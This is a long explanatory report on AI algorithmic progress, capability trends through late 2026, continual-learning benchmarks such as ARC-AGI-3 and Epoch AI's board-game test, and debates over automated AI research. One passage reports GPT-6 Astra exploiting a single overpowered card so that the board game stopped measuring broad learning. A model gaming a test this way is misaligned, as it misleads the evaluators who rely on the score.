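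Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts also grows with compute. Their estimates for large models are 7-fold and 20-fold, whereas Gundlach and colleagues treated the benefit as a constant twofold gain.

### How scale can hide a jump or create one

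A jump can look like a steady trend if it comes from an invention whose benefit grows with compute. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold over those years, the usual method would show tenfold progress in algorithms, even though nobody had invented anything since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which a series of increasingly large models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

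The step in 2017 could therefore have been larger than the smooth curve implies. Estimates of the Transformer's advantage in training efficiency then range from about 20-fold to 77-fold. That equals three or four years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, about 2.8-fold a year, but their rate already includes the Transformer's growing benefit. Byrnes thinks that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, the Transformer's advantage equals 11 to 17 years of progress, which would make it a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard if a similar rate applied before 2017. But much of its effect on what models could do came later, as developers bought more compute.

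A jump can also occur when a method's benefit depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method might look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments and then work much better in large ones. Its first full-scale use would bring a large gain all at once. Forethought adds that later discovery could increase the gain, since a method that would save a factor of 3 today might save a factor of 100 if it were discovered after budgets had grown enormously.

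However, larger budgets also make such methods easier to notice. Forethought argues that if the Transformer were still undiscovered in 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so easily that somebody would notice. The Chinchilla correction fits this pattern, because researchers found it fairly soon after training runs became big enough for the mistake to matter. A large hidden gain is most plausible for a method that few people have tested at scale.

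Byrnes is more interested in what happens after a new paradigm arrives, since he expects one to replace LLMs. Researchers might quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, or they might need thousands of person-years to find many improvements that together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the modest gains since the Transformer favour the first possibility, which supports his expectation that AI would improve suddenly after a paradigm shift. He calls this fairly weak evidence and says he has no experience of training LLMs.

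Byrnes's own example shows why the evidence is weak. A small language model called nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. Byrnes suggests a plausible breakdown of this 600-fold saving: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of the hardware and 8-fold from better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is still 100-fold in seven years, which suggests that developers were not near the limit in 2019. Byrnes replies that the paradigm he expects would not get its abilities from training data. Excluding better data as well still leaves about 12-fold, and it is disputed whether a new paradigm could do without training data.

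### Reasoning models and the trend since 2024

The clearest recent change came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: a mathematics index, the length of task that models can complete half the time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. The best description was two straight lines, with a one-off step up for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast as before.

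The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. The other three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models on their successes. The acceleration may therefore be weaker in other kinds of work.

Figures that Epoch AI published in September 2026 give a rough size for the step. The index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and about 14 a year after them. In mid-September 2024, the new trend line was at 137.3 and the old one at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate and is smaller than the one in chess. The change in slope mattered much more. If the old trend had continued, the index would have reached about 146 by November 2026.

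It actually reached 174. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Epoch AI's trend line, the expected score for that week was about 168, so Fable 5.2 was 6 points ahead. Dividing by 14 points a year gives

$$\frac{174 - 168}{14} \approx 0.43 \text{ years}$$

or about five months. Epoch's 90% range for the next record model at that date ran from about 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at the very top of what the trend allowed. The comparison is also slightly imprecise because Epoch revises scores as it adds results. In June, ProPakistani (2026) reported an Epoch score of 161 for Claude Fable 5, and by September Epoch's figure was 162.5.

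The trend may be bending again. The record rose 11.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the usual rate. But some of that gain was catching up, since the record was slightly below the trend line in August, and two new records are too few to establish a new slope. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within about a week, which suggests that the gain did not depend on one company's secret.

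Scores on individual tests can rise much faster than the broad index. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system learns unfamiliar environments, went from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump in the broad index would take a gain of 140 points from one model to the next, nearly three times the whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2. Existing tests might not measure a gain that large, because a model that answers every question correctly can't score any higher.

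## How well can today's models learn something new?

The best models of late 2026 can work out an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person. They are worse at building on that experience later, because their weights ordinarily stay fixed after release and anything they learn must be stored elsewhere. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) lists three places where an LLM-based system can store new information: the context of the current session, an external memory, and the weights.

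### Learning within a session

A model's context is everything it can draw on at a given moment, including its instructions, the user's messages and files, and its own output so far. A Transformer produces each new token by finding and using the relevant earlier ones. If a user pastes in three invoices rewritten in a company's peculiar format, the model can often rewrite a fourth, even if that format never appeared in its training. The examples affect the model's calculations without changing its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this ability in 2020, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the newsletter *Transformer*.

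In-context learning takes effect at once and needs no training run, but it ends with the session and the space is limited. Several companies offer contexts of one to two million tokens, the larger of which holds about 25 novels. When the context fills up, the software can replace the older part with a summary (called compaction), but any detail the summary leaves out is lost.

A long context takes more compute to process and doesn't always help. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a board-game test, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when the model could fill most of its context, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher with the earlier compaction.

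### Learning through notes

A system can also save its findings to a file or database, then search for the relevant part later and put it back into the context. When Claude seems to remember a user from an earlier chat, it is reading saved text of this kind. The notes last as long as the file or database does. People can read and correct them, and a different model can use them.

Storage is cheap, but writing, searching and rereading notes all take extra computation, and each step can go wrong. A note may omit a detail needed later. A search may return ten similar notes instead of the right one, or the model may rely on an outdated note. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that stored memory only moves the old problem of adding new knowledge without damaging what was there. Old and new experiences now compete for space in a limited context. Notes also suit facts better than skills. "Prices in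 this table are in cents" fits in one line, but an experienced negotiator would struggle to write down everything they do well.

### Learning by changing the weights

A developer can also train a model further after release, using examples of the new knowledge or skill. What the model learns persists in every later session and takes up no context. But this training requires suitable examples, computing power and new safety tests. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier test results may not hold for a model that keeps changing.

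The best-known failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys old knowledge. A tiny program that predicts café bills might have one weight for the price of a coffee and one for the price of a cake, both starting at zero.

1. The program trains on bills for one coffee and one cake, which come to $8. Each correction raises both weights equally, so it settles on $4 and $4, which gives the right total.
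2. It then trains only on bills for a single coffee, which come to $2. The corrections lower the coffee weight to $2 and leave the cake weight at $4.
3. The program now predicts $6 for a coffee and a cake. It has forgotten the first lesson, although weights of $2 and $6 would have fitted both.

The program saw only coffee bills in the second round of training, so nothing protected the first lesson. The same thing happens on a large scale in an LLM, because many skills share its billions of weights or more. Researchers first observed this forgetting in small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger LLMs forget more.

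The most common remedy is to mix old data into the new training. In the café example, the program would have found prices that fit both sets of bills if the second round had included some of the old ones. Developers do this with LLMs, although they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Another remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, which take up about as much memory as a short phone video. The extra weights work well for small adjustments but cannot hold a large new body of skill.

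### Picking up, keeping and inventing

People often confuse three abilities when discussing whether AI can learn. Suppose someone teaches you a card game. You might play sensibly after three hands, which is learning from few examples. You might still play well a month later, which is retention. Or you might notice, without being told, that giving up a small trick early lets you control the end of the game, and start planning around that idea, which is forming a concept yourself.

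A system can have any of these without the others. For example, a database retains everything stored in it but can't work out anything new, and an LLM may learn a game's rules within minutes but lose them when the session ends. Most tests measure some mixture of the first two, and hardly any measure the third on its own.

Many tests of "memory" have a model answer questions about a long history it has been given, which measures its ability to find information rather than to learn. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that stronger evidence of learning comes from tests in which a system receives feedback and then does better on later tasks.

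### Does experience help on the next task?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of that kind, with six sequences of tasks that range from fixing a shared codebase to playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. Within each sequence, the tasks share some hidden structure that a system can discover only by working on them. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with unhelpful column names, using at most 15 trial queries per question. Halfway through, the database's owner reorganises it, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

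A strong model might score well without learning anything, so the researchers ran every system twice, once keeping its experience and once starting afresh on each task. They call the difference the gain, and they report it as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

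On the database questions, a correct answer scores the fraction of the query budget left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without. Its gain was therefore (0.551 − 0.205)/(1 − 0.205), or about 44%.

Most results were lower. The table gives the average gain over all six sequences for two models with different ways of keeping experience.

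| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in context | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which stores and retrieves short memories | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in context | 20.1% | $18 |
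| GPT-5.4 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for most of the systems they tried, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4. Keeping the full history was often practical because the sequences were fairly short, at 12 to 120 tasks each, but it might not be practical over a year of work.

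More capable models did not consistently gain more. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, gained 16.4% with its history in context, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%. Gains also varied by task. With its full history, Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled its score at forecasting furniture sales, from 0.43 to 0.83, but improved little at poker, fixing code, or estimating survival from medical studies with inconsistent records.

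Drawing on past experience sometimes made models perform worse. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of poker stakes) over 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with a notepad. The opponents changed during the sequence, so a lesson learned from one could be wrong for the next.

Asawa gives two examples of how learning failed. In the sales task, a system lowered its forecast after deciding it was too high, then decided the new one was too low and went back to the original. Combining the two pieces of feedback would have led to a forecast somewhere in between. In the medical task, a system dismissed useful notes because it thought they came from a different kind of study. The system lost old information in the first case and rejected new information in the second, and fixing one problem can make the other worse.

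These numbers are for models from the first months of 2026. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard listed twelve systems in late November, and none used a Claude Fable model or anything newer than Claude Opus 4.7, released in April. The researchers didn't test any method that updates weights. They also published no human scores, so we can't tell from a gain of 25% how far models fall short of people.

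Other tests found a similar mixture of modest gains and occasional harm. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary task sequences, which overlap only by chance, with sequences built so that parts of earlier solutions, evidence or working methods become useful again in later tasks. The tasks covered coding, research and reasoning about language. The purpose-built sequences showed more clearly which memory designs could learn something new, while ordinary sequences barely distinguished between them. On ordinary sequences and on separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A disappointing result on a random sequence of tasks may therefore be partly due to the sequence offering little to learn.

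*ContinualSkillBench* gave models 100 connected tasks in each of five fields and found that working through them in order generally helped, though the size of the gain varied widely between models. In *AhaBench* (2026), an agent asks questions to uncover a hidden story. Earlier solved puzzles helped some models with a new one, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which gained about 12.6 points. But once hints stopped, every model lost much of the improvement it had shown with them.

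### Practising a board game

Epoch AI's board-game test has the advantage of a human comparison. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a complicated and fairly obscure card-based game, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. A system plays the opening section ten times, keeping notes, and only the better of its last two attempts counts. There are 21 objectives, and part of the challenge is to discover what they are.

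Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) found that frontier models (the most capable of their day) did not improve over 30 playthroughs of a board game and scored far below expert players. Epoch AI then measured learning more directly by comparing each model's result after eight practice games with its result when it had to score immediately. At first the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without in one setting, and other frontier models achieved two or three more.

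According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it too, but none of those models had worked out its full potential. This is a small example of a model finding a strategy that nobody gave it. Because the strategy made the game a poor test of broader learning, Epoch AI banned the card. Since Astra's release, the best models have averaged above the median human even without the card, and have occasionally matched the top players.

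People still seem to improve more per game than models do, but the evidence is limited. Only 13 people completed the experiment, and Epoch AI calculated their improvement differently from the models', by comparing their last two games with their first two. Epoch AI stopped running 18-game trials of the models because the extra games had little effect. An outside audit found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, and argued that a better note-taking setup might have revealed more learning.

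### From under 1% to 79% on ARC-AGI-3

The most dramatic change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a handful of actions and no instructions, and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The games rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words or cultural symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished on first sight.

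*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an AI a higher score for learning with fewer actions. For each level, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more because they build on what the player has learned. When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.5%.

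| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup suited to the model's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard scores for November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). The other November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

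In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves, while the other setup preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning preserved, even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% at the highest setting without it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with its reasoning discarded after each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI then reran it with the reasoning retained and reported a better result than Opus 5's 30.2%. Some of the early failure therefore came from forgetting between moves, which engineers could fix without improving the model.

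With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model grasped how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. So a score of 79% probably means that a model understood most of the games but failed to work out some others, rather than that it played them all slightly inefficiently.

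### Faster learning or better preparation?

The rise could mean that models learn faster, or that developers prepared them for this kind of game. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, leaving it less to learn during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* raises this concern because ARC Prize believes something similar happened with the two earlier versions of the test. While solving a puzzle from one of those versions, Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the test's own number code, although the prompt didn't include that code.

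Simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation. ARC Prize bases the official scores on 55 unpublished games, whose mechanics mostly differ from those of the 25 public ones. The designers also checked that no two games were so alike that one short program could solve both. But training on similar games could teach a model useful habits, such as trying each button once and noting what moved.

Performance on other puzzles doesn't settle the question either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses still pictures, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games. Later gains on ARC-AGI-3 must therefore have come from something specific to interactive games, which could be exploration, memory between moves or practice on similar games.

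The gains on Earthborne Rangers over the same months suggest that part of the improvement is general, since that game has little in common with games on a coloured grid. Preparation is fair in any case. The human players had spent decades handling objects and playing games, and a model that has learned how to explore will need fewer attempts in a new setting. Preparation is a problem only when people use the score to predict how models will cope with situations they weren't prepared for. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

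Judging by these games, the best models can match or beat people's sample efficiency within a session when the task is small and the rules are consistent, but at much greater expense. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $18 for each game they completed. The sample-efficiency comparison also leaves out training, in which an LLM reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. The games don't test retention either, because a model doesn't need to remember one game to play the next.

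### Attempts to make learning last

Researchers have tried to build networks whose weights can change safely during use. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen one. The small network adjusts its own weights whenever its prediction is badly wrong, so unusual information changes them more than routine text does.

Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, goes further by making a network's layers learn at different speeds. Fast layers adapt immediately to what the model is reading, while slow layers change little, which protects older knowledge. In the café example, today's special offer would change quickly while the regular prices stayed nearly fixed. A prototype called Hope outperformed standard Transformers on several tests. But its largest version had 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3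 Pro, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and probably just made the model forget a little less. His larger objection is that people still have to choose and package the data. A system that learned as people do would collect its own examples, work out what problem it was facing and fit the answer in with what it already knew. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that the method was enough.

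In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced self-adapting language models (SEAL), which address part of Liu's objection by having a model write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes out facts and implications that follow from it, and trains on that text. A second process rewards the kinds of writing that lead to better answers. A model with 7 billion weights went from 33% to 47% accuracy on questions about a passage it could no longer see. Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. However, performance on earlier passages declined as the updates accumulated, so SEAL did not solve catastrophic forgetting.

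Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a more thorough redesign in March 2026, drawing on how children and animals learn. One part of their architecture learns by observing and another by acting. A third part produces internal signals that control when the system switches between them, a job that human engineers do for today's models. Compared with Hope and SEAL, this design would more directly address the gap that Liu describes. But it is a plan for a research programme, and nobody has yet shown that it works at a useful scale.

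The remedies now widely used are much simpler. Google lets its cloud customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA, and companies have given their models longer contexts, searchable stores of documents and places to keep notes. Models are getting better at using these. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a persistent set of files improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it did Claude Opus 4.8's. A model that writes and reads notes well can accumulate some experience with its weights frozen, so this kind of progress needs no new learning algorithm. Asawa doubts that patching finished models is the best approach and would prefer to train systems from the start to keep updating their weights while they work.

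## Does transformative AI need a new way of learning?

Some researchers think AI can't transform the world without a new way of learning, while others expect current methods to be enough with more work. A growing number think current models will find the missing method themselves.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known case that current models lack something essential. By June 2025, he had spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools to tidy his transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors kept improving because they noticed small things about what worked, but the models did not improve. He concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of their raw intelligence.

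Patel compared prompting an LLM to teaching the saxophone through a series of students who get one attempt each. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes about what went wrong for the next student to read. This wouldn't work, however good the notes were. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person.

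Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the gap was serious. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. If so, better note-taking won't fix the underlying problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but won't be an LLM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

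Steven Byrnes argues that there is a limit to what LLMs can achieve by imitating human text. He thinks they get most of their ability from predicting what people would write next, so they do worse the less a task resembles anything in their training data. He expects them to keep improving, as chess programs have, but to stay worse than people at building new ideas on top of other new ideas. An LLM might come up with a new mathematical concept, but he doubts it could spend months developing a field around it, because all the new knowledge would have to fit in its context.

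Byrnes points out that humanity invented language, science and a world economy without anyone supplying training data. He doubts that millions of LLMs, sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years, would do the same. Nobody can run that experiment, but developers could try a smaller one, in which a million copies of a model each work for a week and the next model trains on what they learned. Byrnes expects their mistakes to get into the training data and make each new model more confidently wrong. His critics reply that developers could first test the lessons with experiments and have people review them. So how far this kind of training can improve a system may depend on how well the system can tell its good ideas from its bad ones.

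### Work that can't be practised a thousand times

Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel asked why this had worked so much better for programming than for using ordinary websites and applications, even though software can check the results of both. He answered that a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of an unfinished program to complete, but a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon because Amazon would detect and block them.

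Patel calls tasks that allow this kind of mass practice "grindable". Willison (2025) quotes an earlier version of the idea from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said that a practice environment must be resettable, efficient and rewardable.

Developers can build replicas of websites for AI systems to practice on, and Patel expects this to solve much of the problem with computer use. Replicas won't work for a court case, an election campaign or a new business. The outcome may take years to become clear, and nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. A system has to learn such work from very few examples, but LLMs need enormous numbers in training. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions,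 which is at least 50,000 times as many and perhaps more than a million times. The comparison leaves out everything people see and touch, and whatever evolution built into the brain.

AI companies are betting that enough practice on repeatable tasks will make their models good at everything else. Patel calls this an open question, but he became doubtful when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when users give it long ones. If skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel argues, it may not carry over from office exercises to founding a company.

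### A survey of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field, and 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report also said that current systems can't learn continually, struggle with long-term planning and lack a structured memory of past events.

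The question behind the 76% covered scaling up all current AI approaches, though people sometimes cite the result as a verdict on LLMs. Someone who expected present methods plus a few modest inventions to succeed could also have answered "unlikely", because the question asked only about scaling. It also asked about AGI, which is a stricter standard than transformative AI. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from people in companies. About a fifth of respondents were students. Most respondents therefore worked outside the companies that build the largest models.

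Expert opinion on AI has also been unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that rewording a question can substantially change the answers, and that researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Another survey, in 2025, asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, and AI solved one of the problems in 2026.

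### Differences of degree

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks researchers already have the main ingredients for AGI. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he lists them as Transformers, large-scale training on text, and reasoning.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a more detailed reply to Patel's 2025 essay. He thought people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. In his view, models do this worse than people because they judge their own work poorly and learn less from each attempt, but both weaknesses were a matter of degree and were shrinking. He also thought a lack of lasting learning was not the main obstacle to AI doing most jobs. Software agents in 2025 struggled to match what a person could do in three hours, usually because they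 got confused or planned badly. He guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

Greenblatt's view that models could improve greatly without lasting learning has held up well. By November 2026, Patel agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI was reaching or passing human level at some work with easily checked results, though he still thought it lacked basic learning abilities.

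Anthropic's leaders expected to solve continual learning. Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer, which reports both remarks, also quotes people who think a solution is unnecessary. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models could transform the world without continual learning. Douglas's prediction looks wrong so far. In late November, Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but still couldn't be his video editor.

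### Six months in one session

Learning that carries over between sessions would matter less if a single session could go on long enough. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months to become useful. A model that could fit six months of work in its context might learn the job there and never need to change its weights.

Memory is one obstacle. A Transformer stores intermediate results for every token in a session so that later tokens can refer back to them. Patel calculates in *What I've been thinking about this weekend* that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes per token to store these results, while its weights hold only 0.075 bits per token of training text. Context therefore takes about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do.

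At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of 40-hour weeks comes to about two million words. If each word is one token, Llama would need nearly 700 gigabytes of memory to keep them all in context, about five times the size of its weights. That would be expensive for one worker, but not absurdly so, and newer designs need less memory. But images and the model's own reasoning would add many more tokens.

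Patel mainly objects that what a model learns in one session doesn't carry over to any other. AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and their models learn nothing from that work, although it exposes them to what organisations need and which mistakes they tend to make. He also thinks that people generalise better because they compress their experience instead of keeping all of it. Long sessions might therefore produce competent individual workers without adding to what the next model knows.

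### Could present models find the missing method?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepted much of Patel's argument in 2025 but expected a much shorter wait. He thought AI would take over programming and then AI research, and would find within months a learning method that people might have found in 2032. In the group's *AI 2027* scenario, developers start with a crude version, retraining a model on its recent work every week and later every day, until automated research finds something better.

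The group shortened its forecasts sharply on 10 November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, all the forecasters behind the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that can take over AI research from people, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously given a median date of about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

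Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

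Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel argued earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that nobody can automate even one job by building in a fixed set of skills, because every day's work requires judgment and context learned on the job. If that applies to AI research, the automated researcher would already need the ability to learn on the job that it was supposed to discover.

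The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a similar objection in *I don't think we are close to “AI scientists”* (May 2026). Scientists absorb patterns from their experiments that they can't put into words, and the resulting hunches lead them to new ideas. LLMs acquire this kind of knowledge mainly in training. Lee found that ChatGPT, which had learned his style from its training data, could identify him as the author of an unpublished essay from 2012 but couldn't explain how. He doubts that a model with frozen weights could develop the same feel for new experimental results.

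Patel has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted superintelligence by 2030 as a result of automated AI research. He now believes AI research depends less on learning on the job than most work does. Researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient without a theory of why. Karpathy saw a small example of this in March 2026, when an agent worked overnight on a training setup he had tuned by hand for months and found improvements he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

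Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel, argued that the hard part is finding measures of intelligence that a system can't game. Patel replied that good ones exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. This tests the missing ability directly, but preparation could also raise the score, as it may have on ARC-AGI-3.

Agents have done worse on research questions without a ready-made measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished AI studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both results. Before the test, the researchers asked twelve of their coauthors what would most likely keep the agents from complete success. Seven said creativity and judgment, and only one said execution.

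### Does solving old problems take new concepts?

The debate *Do confident short timelines make sense* treats the ability to gain ideas "originarily", or from scratch, as the test of general intelligence. Mathematics is a good place to look for this ability because AI has now solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and computers can check many of the proofs.

The Jacobian conjecture was about when formulas that turn one set of numbers into another can be reversed by a second set of formulas. By July 2026, researchers using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Finding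 it therefore took some insight, but it consists of ordinary polynomials and can be stated without any new concept.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Patel thinks that current AI succeeds in mathematics mostly through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. If so, the manuscripts show how many open problems people could have solved by combining existing ideas.

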